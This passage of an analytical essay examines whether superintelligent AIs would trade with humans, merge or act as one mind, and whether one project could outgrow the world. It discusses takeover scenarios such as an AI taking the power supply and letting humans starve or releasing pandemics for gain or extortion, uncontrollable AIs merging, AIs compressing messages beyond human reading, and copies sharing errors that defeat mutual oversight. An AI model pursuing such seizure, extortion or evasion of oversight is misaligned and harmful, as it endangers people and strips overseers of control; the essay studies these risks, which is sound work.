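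Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some jobs for a while, perhaps because robots have clumsier hands or because training data is hard to get. They think these absolute advantages will probably disappear eventually, so the long-term case for trade depends on comparative advantage.

Here Salib and Goldstein draw on the economist Noah Smith, whose article *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* disputes the fear that people will become obsolete like horses. Their own example is an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it never runs out of work, and any computing power it uses to steer maintenance robots is computing power it can't use to find primes. It might therefore pay people to look after its servers, perhaps by giving them the formula for a vaccine.

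They recognise that an AI can copy itself and so is unlikely to be short of time. Chips or energy would limit it instead, and they argue that what happens to people depends on which of the two is scarcer, because people need energy to live but don't need AI chips. If the AI is short of energy and uses less of it than a person to do the same job, it will do the job itself, and its best course is to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of chips, it can save chips by hiring people and pay them in energy or anything else it has plenty of.

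This answers the objection about copying, but a shortage of chips may not last. *Conversation with Noah Smith* argues against Smith that comparative advantage needs a limit specific to each producer, such as a cap on how much computing hardware the AI can build. Over time, an AI would gain more by putting its resources into new chip factories than by supporting human workers. Chip factories use energy, land and materials, so in the long run a shortage of chips becomes a shortage of things that people also need.

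Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might get around an energy shortage by developing fusion, and then be short of chips again. Fusion could postpone the energy shortage for a long time. However, their example works because the AI's demand for primes is unlimited, and such an AI would eventually find a use for the extra energy too.

AIs might also trade for what people own. If an AI can use a piece of land better than its owner can, it could offer a price that suits both of them. Salib and Goldstein accept that this reason for trade disappears once AIs have bought the resources. In an online discussion of the article, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib replied that there were no guarantees, but that there was a good chance worthwhile trade would last substantially longer than people expect.

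### A job that doesn't pay for food

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepted that people might always find work and asked what it would pay. His argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy,

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ,

where L is labour, K is machinery and other capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is

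a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ.

Because a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. AIs that can do any job count as extra labour.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AIs multiply the supply of labour by 100, wages fall to about 16% of their old level. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages fall only to 63%, and technology that makes everything 1.6 times as productive would offset that fall. This is why Barnett thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years after AIs can do every job. He is pessimistic about the longer term because investment can't expand land and energy, and because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, output per unit of input would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

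In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. With AIs in the labour force, the floor is the cost of running an AI, which may be much lower than the cost of feeding a person. AIs might also bid up the price of land, and food with it. Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls these numbers guesses, and they take into account laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer to hire people.

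The usual reply is that humans and AIs are different enough to specialise. *AGI will not make labor worthless* takes this view, but accepts that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people enough to eat. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* traces most of the dispute to beliefs about what AI will be able to do. If AI becomes cheap and capable enough at every task, the market price of labour falls towards zero. A superintelligence is by definition capable enough at practically every task, so the open questions are how cheap it will be to run and how much people or AIs will pay for work simply because a human did it.

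People might also live on a share of AI profits or on government payments. They would then be owners and customers of an economy that no longer needed their work, and their income would depend on the AIs continuing to respect their claims.

### Whether the AI would keep to the bargain

Salib and Goldstein use a game to show that an AI would respect such claims. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If one attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If they trade, each gets 3, but they can trade again in the next round. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned more from trade than it could have won by attacking.

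The result depends on both sides caring about distant rounds nearly as much as the present one. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds were necessary. That is true only if the sides are extremely patient. If each round is worth δ times the one before, trade for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the total never gets past 3,000, however long the trade goes on. A small chance in each round that trade will end has the same effect. With one round a day, a risk of about 20% a year would be enough to make a surprise attack the better choice. The numbers in the game are only illustrative, and more frequent trade would help, but the problem doesn't go away by itself.

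Treating the reward for attacking as fixed also understates it in the long run. A winner could keep using what it captured, as the AI in the cat-video example would, so its winnings should grow over time along with the gains from trade.

Trade is less likely to prevent conflict if both sides can foresee its end. In the AXRP interview, Filan pointed out that AIs are likely to improve faster than people. If both sides can foresee a time when the AIs will take everything, the humans have a reason to strike before then, and the AIs have a reason to strike first. Salib agreed that a predictable end in the near future would probably lead to conflict now. His argument requires both sides to believe that worthwhile trade might continue indefinitely. Filan asked whether this meant that nobody should study how long human comparative advantage will last.

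Salib answered that early trade would at least bring AIs within the law, which could then shape what came later. For example, Salib and Goldstein suggest barring AIs from getting better at some jobs that people still do best. An AI that obeyed this rule would need people, but only because the rule had kept it from learning their jobs. Salib and Goldstein also say that legal rights make no difference to an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear from conflict and nothing to gain from trade.

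Barnett had supported similar rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He argued that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would gain more by buying or making them openly than by stealing them, since theft could get it imprisoned or switched off. One commenter replied that the AI would get more paperclips by owning property and starting pandemics than by owning property alone. Suppose people are handling their side of a contract badly, and the AI could double its wealth if they fell ill and died. Even if starting a pandemic carried a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything, the AI's expected wealth would be 1.2 times what it has now.

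Barnett appealed to the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents fight because they fail to reach a bargain, and that differences in values alone do not explain war. The commenter answered that the bargain here would be extortion, since the AI would demand payment for not releasing a disease and could demand more five minutes later. An AI might also profit from a secret attack when it could not threaten one openly. Barnett's case is reasonable for an AI that the police can catch, but a superintelligence would probably have much better odds than 60%.

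### A stronger side that doesn't need to buy

Even without violence, trade may never get started. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, modelled two agents that each divide their money between their own products and the other's. Let a be the benefit the first agent gets from a dollar spent on itself, b the benefit from a dollar spent on the other, and q the fraction of its money that the other spends in return. In the long run, buying from the other pays only if

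b ≥ a (1 + 1/q).

Since q can't be more than 1, b must be at least twice a. An agent keeps a dollar it spends at home, but a dollar it sends to the other agent comes back only when that agent buys something. If neither is buying, neither gains by starting, so no trade is always a stable outcome. A superintelligence that bought almost nothing from humans would have a q close to zero, and humans would do better not to buy even its excellent products, because little of their money would come back.

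The exact doubling rule shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the model fixes each agent's spending pattern and leaves out bargaining over prices. A real seller without customers would lower its price. But the model does show that humans can't live by trading with a superintelligence unless it wants something from them.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, granted the pessimists a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans and is too strong for them to punish, and asked whether it would still take everything. In his main example it wants zinc, which humans mine. If humans can move to the territory of a rival superintelligence, it takes less so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, it can take all the zinc at once, after which people will produce little, or take a moderate share every year and leave them a reason to keep mining. Let S be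 the first year's haul from taking everything, s the haul in each later year, and T the yearly haul from taxing. Taxing pays if

δ (S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S is 100, s is 5 and T is 30, the superintelligence will tax if it values next year's zinc at least 74% as much as this year's. Thompson thinks a mind that could live indefinitely would easily be that patient.

This is a more realistic source of restraint than the theorem of comparative advantage, because it doesn't assume secure property. But in this version the superintelligence never trades with humans. It takes from them and leaves them enough to keep producing. It trades only in Thompson's bleakest case, where it has a single chance to take what humans have. If humans refuse to produce more than they need to survive, there is little to steal, so a patient superintelligence may pay them in advance to produce more.

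This argument depends on humans being worth keeping as miners. Thompson defends that assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, since the superintelligence has better uses for its processing power than mining zinc. But if it could run the mines itself with cheap machines, output would not fall after a seizure. If s were 40 instead of 5 in the example, taxing would never be better than seizing, however patient the superintelligence was.

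## Whether several AIs would trade, merge or act as one mind

Trade requires at least two parties with separate interests, and separate parties are harder to count among AIs than among people. If a superintelligence copies itself, the copies might be rivals it has to bargain with, or they might be no more separate than the two halves of a brain. Separate AIs could also merge into one system and stop trading, even if trade still benefited them.

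### Copies that drift apart

On 27 September 2000, Leitl told the Extropians list that only one AI would matter, the first to enter a loop of self-enhancement. It would wipe out the competition and then "radiate", as one ancestral species branches into many. Yudkowsky asked what goal branching would serve, since it wouldn't help an AI survive, be happy or change the world in any particular way. He thought a superintelligence would branch only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify to its own detriment.

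Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, thought Yudkowsky was tacitly assuming either that a superintelligence would never choose to copy itself or that its error-checking would always be perfect. Otherwise, some copies would contain errors, and later copies would drift from the original.

Yudkowsky replied that he found both assumptions much more plausible than the alternatives. Even if a mind had to make decisions in several places, it could run identical algorithms in all of them, which would prevent any major conflict. The parts might still disagree "about the third decimal place", but they could compromise or flip a coin if somebody had planned for this. He wrote that the result would be a multicellular organism that couldn't get cancer, rather than a society.

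Yudkowsky was right about copying errors. Living cells can't avoid mutation, but a computer can check each copy by comparing a short fingerprint of it with the original's. A good 256-bit fingerprint would miss about one random error in 10⁷⁷. J. R. Molloy, another list member, objected that Yudkowsky wasn't superintelligent and so couldn't know how hard reliable checking would look to a superintelligence. But the comparison is equally easy however intelligent the copied program is.

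Molloy also asked why a superintelligence couldn't have cancer, which is harder to answer. A part of the mind could go wrong because of something it learned after it was copied, and a changed fingerprint wouldn't reveal the fault, because learning is supposed to change the fingerprint. Copies that do different jobs will learn different things. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on LessWrong, argues that AIs with identical weights should collaborate better than people, because a developer can apply any further training to all of them. A commenter doubted this, arguing that training a model for one task slightly damages its performance on others, so nobody could merge a million separately trained copies into one model of the same size that did every task equally well.

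Two copies of an AI can know different things and still share an aim, in which case they can tell each other what they know. But running the same algorithm doesn't guarantee that they share an aim. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep itself running, and two copies of it share a building with one working generator. They will compete for the generator because the same algorithm makes each copy try to keep itself running. Yudkowsky's organism therefore needs a goal that doesn't refer to the copy pursuing it, such as proving theorems, which both copies can serve by helping whichever is better placed to do it.

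Leitl expected AIs to compete from the start. In his account, the first AI to emerge on a network would spread mutated copies of itself like a computer worm. Copying a program takes much less time than building another computer, even with nanotechnology, so the copies would run short of hardware immediately and the less fit would disappear. A few days later, he added that anything that copies itself imperfectly with limited resources is subject to Darwinian selection, and that he couldn't see how it would ever escape it.

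The shortage of hardware is plausible, but the mutations need explaining. Natural selection works only if the copies differ in ways that they pass on, and an AI that wanted its goals carried out would try to copy those goals exactly. It might create variants on purpose to find improvements, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive of coding agents. But it could test them in isolation and delete the failures, which is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection.

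### The limit on distance

Leitl also argued that a growing mind must either stop at a certain diameter, which limits its influence, or make a remote clone of itself, which creates a population of superintelligences. As Leitl understood Yudkowsky's plan, the clones would be so brittle that none could turn malign, and each would be designed to stay out of the others' territory. Leitl thought this required many complex assumptions.

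The speed of light limits how closely distant parts of an AI could coordinate. A signal needs at least 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, that would feel like just over a minute, which is slow for a single thought but fast enough for sending messages. A message to Mars at its farthest would seem to take about two weeks. Sending a question to the nearest star and getting an answer would take eight and a half years, which would feel like 8,500, so an AI there would have to make its own decisions.

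Yudkowsky had already allowed for separate decisions, and distance alone doesn't create separate interests. Before the telegraph, governments sent ambassadors abroad with written instructions and waited months for news. Some ambassadors pursued their own interests, and others met situations that nobody had foreseen. Sending a copy of yourself could prevent such disloyalty, but the copy could still meet situations you hadn't foreseen. If the copies had a precise goal, such as finding prime numbers, they would probably still agree after a thousand years of different experiences. If their goal were as vague as helping people to flourish, they could disagree about much more than small details.

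A superintelligence spread over many stars may well turn into several, because signals take years to travel between them. Signal delay is not much of an obstacle to unity on one planet, where the question of a lone AI would first arise.

### One runner or a dozen

The argument resumed on SL4 in May 2004, when Mark Waser wanted several benevolent, or "Friendly", AIs to keep watch on one another. Yudkowsky replied with part of a letter he had written a year earlier to the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. In it, he argued that the sharp line between groups and individuals is peculiar to humans, who have to solve big problems with many people because they can't use one big human.

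His illustration was a culture that sends messages by runner. A message doesn't arrive if any of the runner's subsystems fails, such as the knees, heart or stomach, so people learn never to entrust an urgent message to one runner. Then two runners appear who can merge into a single runner with a spare for every subsystem. People still refuse to trust "one runner", although the merged runner stops only if both copies of the same subsystem fail.

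Suppose there are N subsystems, and each fails independently with probability p. One runner arrives with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ,

and the merged pair with probability

(1 − p²)ᴺ.

If M runners set out separately, the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)ᴹ.

The table gives the results when p is 0.1.

| Chance that the message arrives | N = 3 | N = 19 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
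| One runner | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.00003 |
| Two separate runners | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |
| Merged pair | 0.97 | 0.826 | 0.37 |
| Twelve separate runners | 0.9999998 | 0.825 | 0.0003 |

The merged pair arrives whenever at least one of two separate runners would. It stops only if both copies of some subsystem have failed, and in that case neither runner could have arrived alone. It can also arrive when both runners would have collapsed alone. If one has bad knees and the other a bad heart, they still have between them all the working parts for one complete runner.

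Yudkowsky also wrote that the merged runner was probably much more reliable than a dozen separate ones. That depends on N, the number of subsystems. With three subsystems, all twelve separate runners fail together about once in six million attempts, while the merged pair fails 3% of the time. The merged pair becomes more reliable only at 19 subsystems. With 100, it would take about 17,000 separate runners to match it. A mind presumably has many parts that all have to work, so the large-N case is the relevant one.

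The calculation assumes that merging adds no new way to fail. In practice, the merged pair needs a mechanism to detect a failed knee and switch to the spare, and this mechanism can fail too. If it fails 5% of the time, the merged pair with three subsystems arrives 92.2% of the time, slightly less often than two separate runners at 92.7%.

### A mistake they all make

Waser worried about a different kind of failure. In his scenario, a Friendly AI thinks of an improvement to its own goals, tests it and adopts it. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the improvement turns out to be catastrophic for humans. Three other Friendly AIs that have not adopted it see the problem and outvote the first AI, which then reverses the change.

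The runner formula doesn't apply here, because squaring p is correct only if a failure in one copy doesn't make a failure in the other more likely. Knee injuries may meet that condition, but a bad idea that survives testing does so because it looks good, and it will look equally good to an identical mind with the same evidence. A merged mind would also adopt the idea in all its parts at once. The chance that every part is wrong is then p rather than p², so the spares give no protection.

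The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two guidance computers in case one broke down. Both ran the same software, so when a number was too large for it to handle, they shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket destroyed itself shortly afterwards.

Even if the copies share only some of their flaws, merging them works much less well. Suppose each of the runner's 100 subsystems still fails 10% of the time, but half of these failures come from a flaw that both copies have. The merged pair's chance of success falls from 37% to about 0.45%. Two separate runners with the same flaws would do no better, because a shared flaw would stop both of them too. Waser's objection therefore shows that both arrangements are much less safe than the formula suggests, but not that separate copies are safer than a merged mind.

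Humanity is saved in Waser's story because the other three AIs are different from the first. If four AIs each had an independent 10% chance of adopting a bad change, three or more would adopt it only about 0.4% of the time. Four identical AIs that judged the same evidence in the same way would vote unanimously to adopt it 10% of the time.

*Odds Law* (2026) contains a general version of this point. If any two members' votes have a correlation of γ, the vote share of n members is only as stable as that of

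n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With γ at 0.5, four voters are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a million are worth two. Majority voting can still get arbitrarily close to the truth if the shared influences never make members more likely to be wrong than right. But if some situations mislead most of the committee, it will get those wrong however many copies vote.

A single AI could get Waser's protection by trying a new goal in one part of its mind and letting the unchanged parts reverse it, much as software companies release an update to a few users first. Waser anticipated this and said that an AI with strong enough partitions ought to count as several AIs. This argument has some merit, because an AI whose parts can overrule one another about goals has lost some of the uniformity that was supposed to keep the organism free of conflict.

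The runners also differ from AIs in that one successful runner is enough, while one failed AI might be enough to cause a disaster. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) show why this matters with a simple example in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Suppose two observers are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm occurs only when both are wrong, it occurs 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when their errors are completely shared. If harm occurs when either is wrong, it occurs 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with shared ones. Having members who make different mistakes therefore makes a committee safer if it must agree before acting, but may only add to the danger if any member can do terrible damage alone.

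### How often copies fail together

Beaumaster and Schrater measured shared errors in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange hints. In their version, each player secretly followed one of two conventions about what a hint means. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and judged which convention each player used. The table covers only players who had received a hint, so the models had some evidence for their judgments.

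| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | Worth in independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 1.31 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 1.16 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 1.48 |

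The last column shows how many independent observers, each as accurate as the model, would all be wrong as often as the copies were. For Opus 5.5, three independent observers would all be wrong about 0.15% of the time, but three copies were all wrong 9% of the time. Better models make fewer mistakes, but every copy makes most of those that remain. When one GPT-5.4-mini observer misread a player, three other copies all did the same 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5.

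At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate about these players. Mixing different Claude models helped a little. The members of a mixed team were all wrong at once less often than the members of a team of Opus copies, even though they were less accurate on average. A less accurate adviser can still be useful if it is wrong in different cases.

Copies also share errors in rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that on its main set of questions, errors in two answers from the same small model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.6 for answers from different models. A model would therefore gain more from consulting a different model than a copy of itself, although the two models' errors would still be far from independent.

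The same is true of forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, although that comes from earlier research on other questions, and some correlation is expected because some events surprise everybody. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

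These results matter for the claim that a superintelligence would need other minds to catch its mistakes. Copies of it would be poor at catching them, and AIs that other companies had trained on much the same text might not be much better. People might make more varied mistakes, but Beaumaster and Schrater found that people share errors too. Three people judging the emotion in a video clip were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, shared more errors than forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training did not share more errors. If seeing each other's forecasts caused the difference, minds that pool all their information, as merged AIs would, lose some of their ability to correct each other.

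A committee can partly compensate for shared errors by changing its voting rule. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models that had to approve or reject cases. Predictions that allowed for shared errors matched the committees' results better than predictions that assumed independence (R² of 0.97 against 0.84). Setting the approval threshold by how serious each kind of mistake is, instead of by simple majority, reduced the loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Waser's AIs might similarly do better to require unanimity before any of them changed its goals, though no threshold helps when all the members are confidently wrong.

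### Trading or merging

The copies discussed so far started as one AI, but in July 2008 Dai asked about AIs that start out separate, with different goals, and want to cooperate. Dai compared them to two companies. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the costs of getting managers and staff to act in the owners' interests. A merged company pays agency costs for as long as it exists, which is one reason the whole economy isn't a single firm.

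AIs might be able to merge without them. Suppose the first AI's goals give each outcome a value of U₁, and the second's give it a value of U₂. Together they could build a third AI that tries to maximise

w U₁ + (1 − w) U₂,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that they have agreed on, and then hand over everything they know and own. The new AI wouldn't have a career or a family to put first. The two founders would only have to check, while building it, that it really pursued the agreed combination. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

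Merging saves resources because the AIs check the new AI only once, whereas trade requires haggling and enforcement every year. If trade uses 20 units of resources a year and the check uses 100, merging uses less in total after five years. An AI that expects to last for thousands of years would merge even if the check used an extremely large amount. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily turn into a singleton.

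He also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goal, as long as somebody verified that nobody cheated. Verifying this might require a trusted third party, and there would be none when only two such groups were left, so the process could stop just short of a singleton.

By September, Dai had found a deeper problem. His *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes two AIs that each want at least 60% of the universe for their own project and care about nothing else. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting or by splitting the universe equally. A merged AI that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever project was more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The AI with the less promising project would foresee this and refuse to merge. Choosing the project by coin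 toss would give each AI about an even chance, but an AI that maximises expected value never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two outcomes.

The two AIs could probably overcome this obstacle by tossing the coin first and then building a successor that serves the winner. They would still have one contract to enforce, because the loser might try to back out after the toss.

In Dai's second example, two AIs with different beliefs find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its combination, so it will try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from a try, and leave the safe alone. Both AIs therefore refuse to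 merge.

Dai took this to show that merging can conflict with standard decision theory. The AIs may also lose a lot by staying separate. At most one guess can be right, so if whoever opens the safe keeps the contents, the two attempts bring in at most 3 units and use up money worth 4. Neither AI would agree to merge, even though the merged AI would make the better decision. Very capable minds might avoid this loss by treating each other's confidence as evidence, but Dai assumed that they have different prior beliefs, and evidence doesn't always remove such differences.

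Merging is harder still for AIs like today's. Dai's plan requires goals that the AIs can write down and add together, but whatever goals a language model has are spread across billions of weights that also store everything else it has learned. Owners' control over their AIs could be another obstacle. In the later *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai still expected AIs to coordinate far more easily than people, but he pointed out that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works could hardly merge with one that doesn't. If only the uncontrollable AIs can merge, they will have an advantage over the rest.

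### Counting a collective

A large group of AIs could also stay separate but work together so well that we might treat the whole group as one AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered this possibility in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He noted that chimpanzees lost control of the world to millions of humans whose culture made them far more capable as a group, rather than to any one clever human. Even if developers trained only one AGI, they would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned.

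Ngo compared such a collective with a single AGI that can do the same amount of high-level work. The single AGI would probably be more efficient, because one training process would have fitted its parts together. He thought a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people together. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about one big human. The collective would be more flexible, because it could reorganise itself as easily as a company changes its procedures. It might also be easier for people to understand, since its members would have to send each other messages in a common language. Donald Hobson, a commenter, replied that if people limited the length of the messages, the AIs would compress them until they looked like noise.

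A collective could also be harder to correct. When a whole group succeeds or fails, it is difficult to tell which member was responsible, and a member learning a new skill may disrupt the others' work and so learn to stop trying. The members' goals might conflict, making the group less single-minded, or competition among them might lead the group to behave dangerously. Ngo did not decide which kind of AGI was safer.

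He doubted Dai's view that easy coordination would be decisive. He argued that differences in intelligence between AIs would probably matter more, and that people would hesitate to give one AI all their resources without knowing whether they could trust it. If all the AIs in a merger served the same person, that person would in effect become a dictator. These are good reasons for people to forbid mergers, but AIs that no longer needed permission could still merge.

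Hobson doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and several, but suggested two tests. Under the first, there are several AIs if they have different ultimate goals and have to deal with each other strategically. Under the second, there are several if cutting the cables between two sets of computers would leave both still pursuing goals. The thousand Claude agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem were probably one AI by the first test, but they were a thousand by the second.

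The first test is the right one for trade, because whether an AI has anybody to bargain with depends on goals. The second is more useful for judging whether the system would survive an attack on one of its data centres. Neither shows whether the parts would notice each other's mistakes.

### How well copies work together

Even copies with identical goals don't coordinate automatically. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can signal to him by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. The pair gains 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Either player can instead end the game and take a point or less.

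If the players have agreed that "on" means cat, using the light is worth 10 points. Without an agreement, they should remove the wall and take a guaranteed 5. Many leading models used the light anyway, but differed on what it meant. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for a cat, so it did well when paired with itself, but other models treated "on" as the natural signal for a dog.

The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This made things worse, although it should have helped if identical minds automatically think alike. GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall in about 75% of games and now did so in only 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, which had almost always removed the wall, now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. The copies had the same weights but different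 roles, and the same mind can reason differently from a different starting point.

A short written rule against arbitrary conventions fixed this game, and agents given the rule consistently removed the wall. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that designers need to plan for conflicts in advance. It also limits what we can infer from the experiment about a lone superintelligence, which could decide before copying itself that "on" means cat.

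Copies that can talk to each other also perform worse when the information they need is split between them. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model half of the information each and compared them with one copy that had all of it. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the weakest models were roughly half as successful in pairs as alone. They invented facts, failed to ask their partner for missing ones, and accepted answers without checking them. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, and instructions aimed at these failures reduced it substantially. If the trend continued, a superintelligence would lose very little by dividing its work among copies.

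Some evidence points the other way. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told agents to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. This shouldn't happen in an organism of the kind Yudkowsky described, so giving agents the same instruction evidently isn't enough to make them share a goal.

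Agents have similar problems when they develop software together. In *CooperBench* (2026), agents clearly told their partners what they were doing, but the partners carried on as if nobody were doing it. The paper suggests that training may have taught agents to verify everything themselves, whereas teamwork requires some trust. Anthropic gave swarms of agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, and also found coordination much harder when agents depended on one another's work.

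Large groups of copies can still manage projects like these. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, windows and an installer. In the second Fermat run, each helper worked on its own branch of the project and merged finished pieces into a common version. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, the resulting proof was a seventh as long as the first run's and took a third as many tokens. Lean checked every step of that proof, but no comparable checker exists for a whole operating system, and if one agent missed a flaw there, the others could easily have missed it too.

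## Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world

The thousand Claude agents in the second Fermat run organised themselves, but they ran on chips and electricity from other companies. A mature superintelligence might make its own, but a project that is still growing has to buy them from suppliers who also sell to its competitors. The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about whether such a project could still outgrow the rest of the world. Near the end, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

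### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another, as a better lathe helps make a better drill, which helps make a better lathe. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and continues improving its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

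The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for thinking, and then use those tools to build better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it much more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs should be different.

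Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools affected too little of the work. Most of the work of writing a good argument happens in the brain, which a better word processor doesn't improve. Kaj Sotala, whose summary of the debate appears in the book, illustrated this with numbers. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better makes the team only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team gains 25%. Similarly, a firm that creates only 1% of the progress it uses, and gets the rest from outside, gains 0.5% by becoming 50% more inventive.

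As Yudkowsky argued, an AI that does research differs from a computer mouse because it does the thinking itself. However, that doesn't answer Hanson's point about the size of the community. A project's share of the world's progress depends on its size, and their debate is now dated because it was about a small project that nobody had noticed. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even this was nowhere near enough to take over the world. But a company that already does a tenth of the world's AI research only has to become nine times as productive to match everyone else combined, which takes fewer than four doublings.

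### Bringing suppliers and research inside

In his post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky asked why no country had ever used computers to make better computers until it ruled the world. He answered that a group with better software still depends on Intel for chips and on the power company for electricity. It can't improve either without giving its ideas to outsiders, so its gains compound only through the work it does itself. A project that does more of the work itself is more likely to outgrow the others.

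Molecular nanotechnology could let a project do its own manufacturing, since a factory that builds things from atoms can find its parts in the environment and make its own solar cells. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might still arrive without producing a winner. Factories would gradually become able to copy themselves, making 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 99%, while still needing one last expensive chip. By the time one country had a complete version, others would have nearly complete ones, as well as nuclear missiles. Designing everything the factories made would also take an enormous number of engineers, even if production cost almost nothing.

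In Yudkowsky's account, the situation looks much more dangerous once a project also does its own research. Suppose that nanotechnology has produced computers that can run copies of human minds at 10,000 times normal speed, and that one team has working copies a day before its rivals. In that day, the copies can do 27 years of thinking about how to make themselves faster. Yudkowsky didn't expect this particular future, but used it to argue that races become less stable as the competitors depend less on outsiders. He guessed that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because it would arrive without the factories that make its chips. A nanofactory with a library of designs might let its owner do so.

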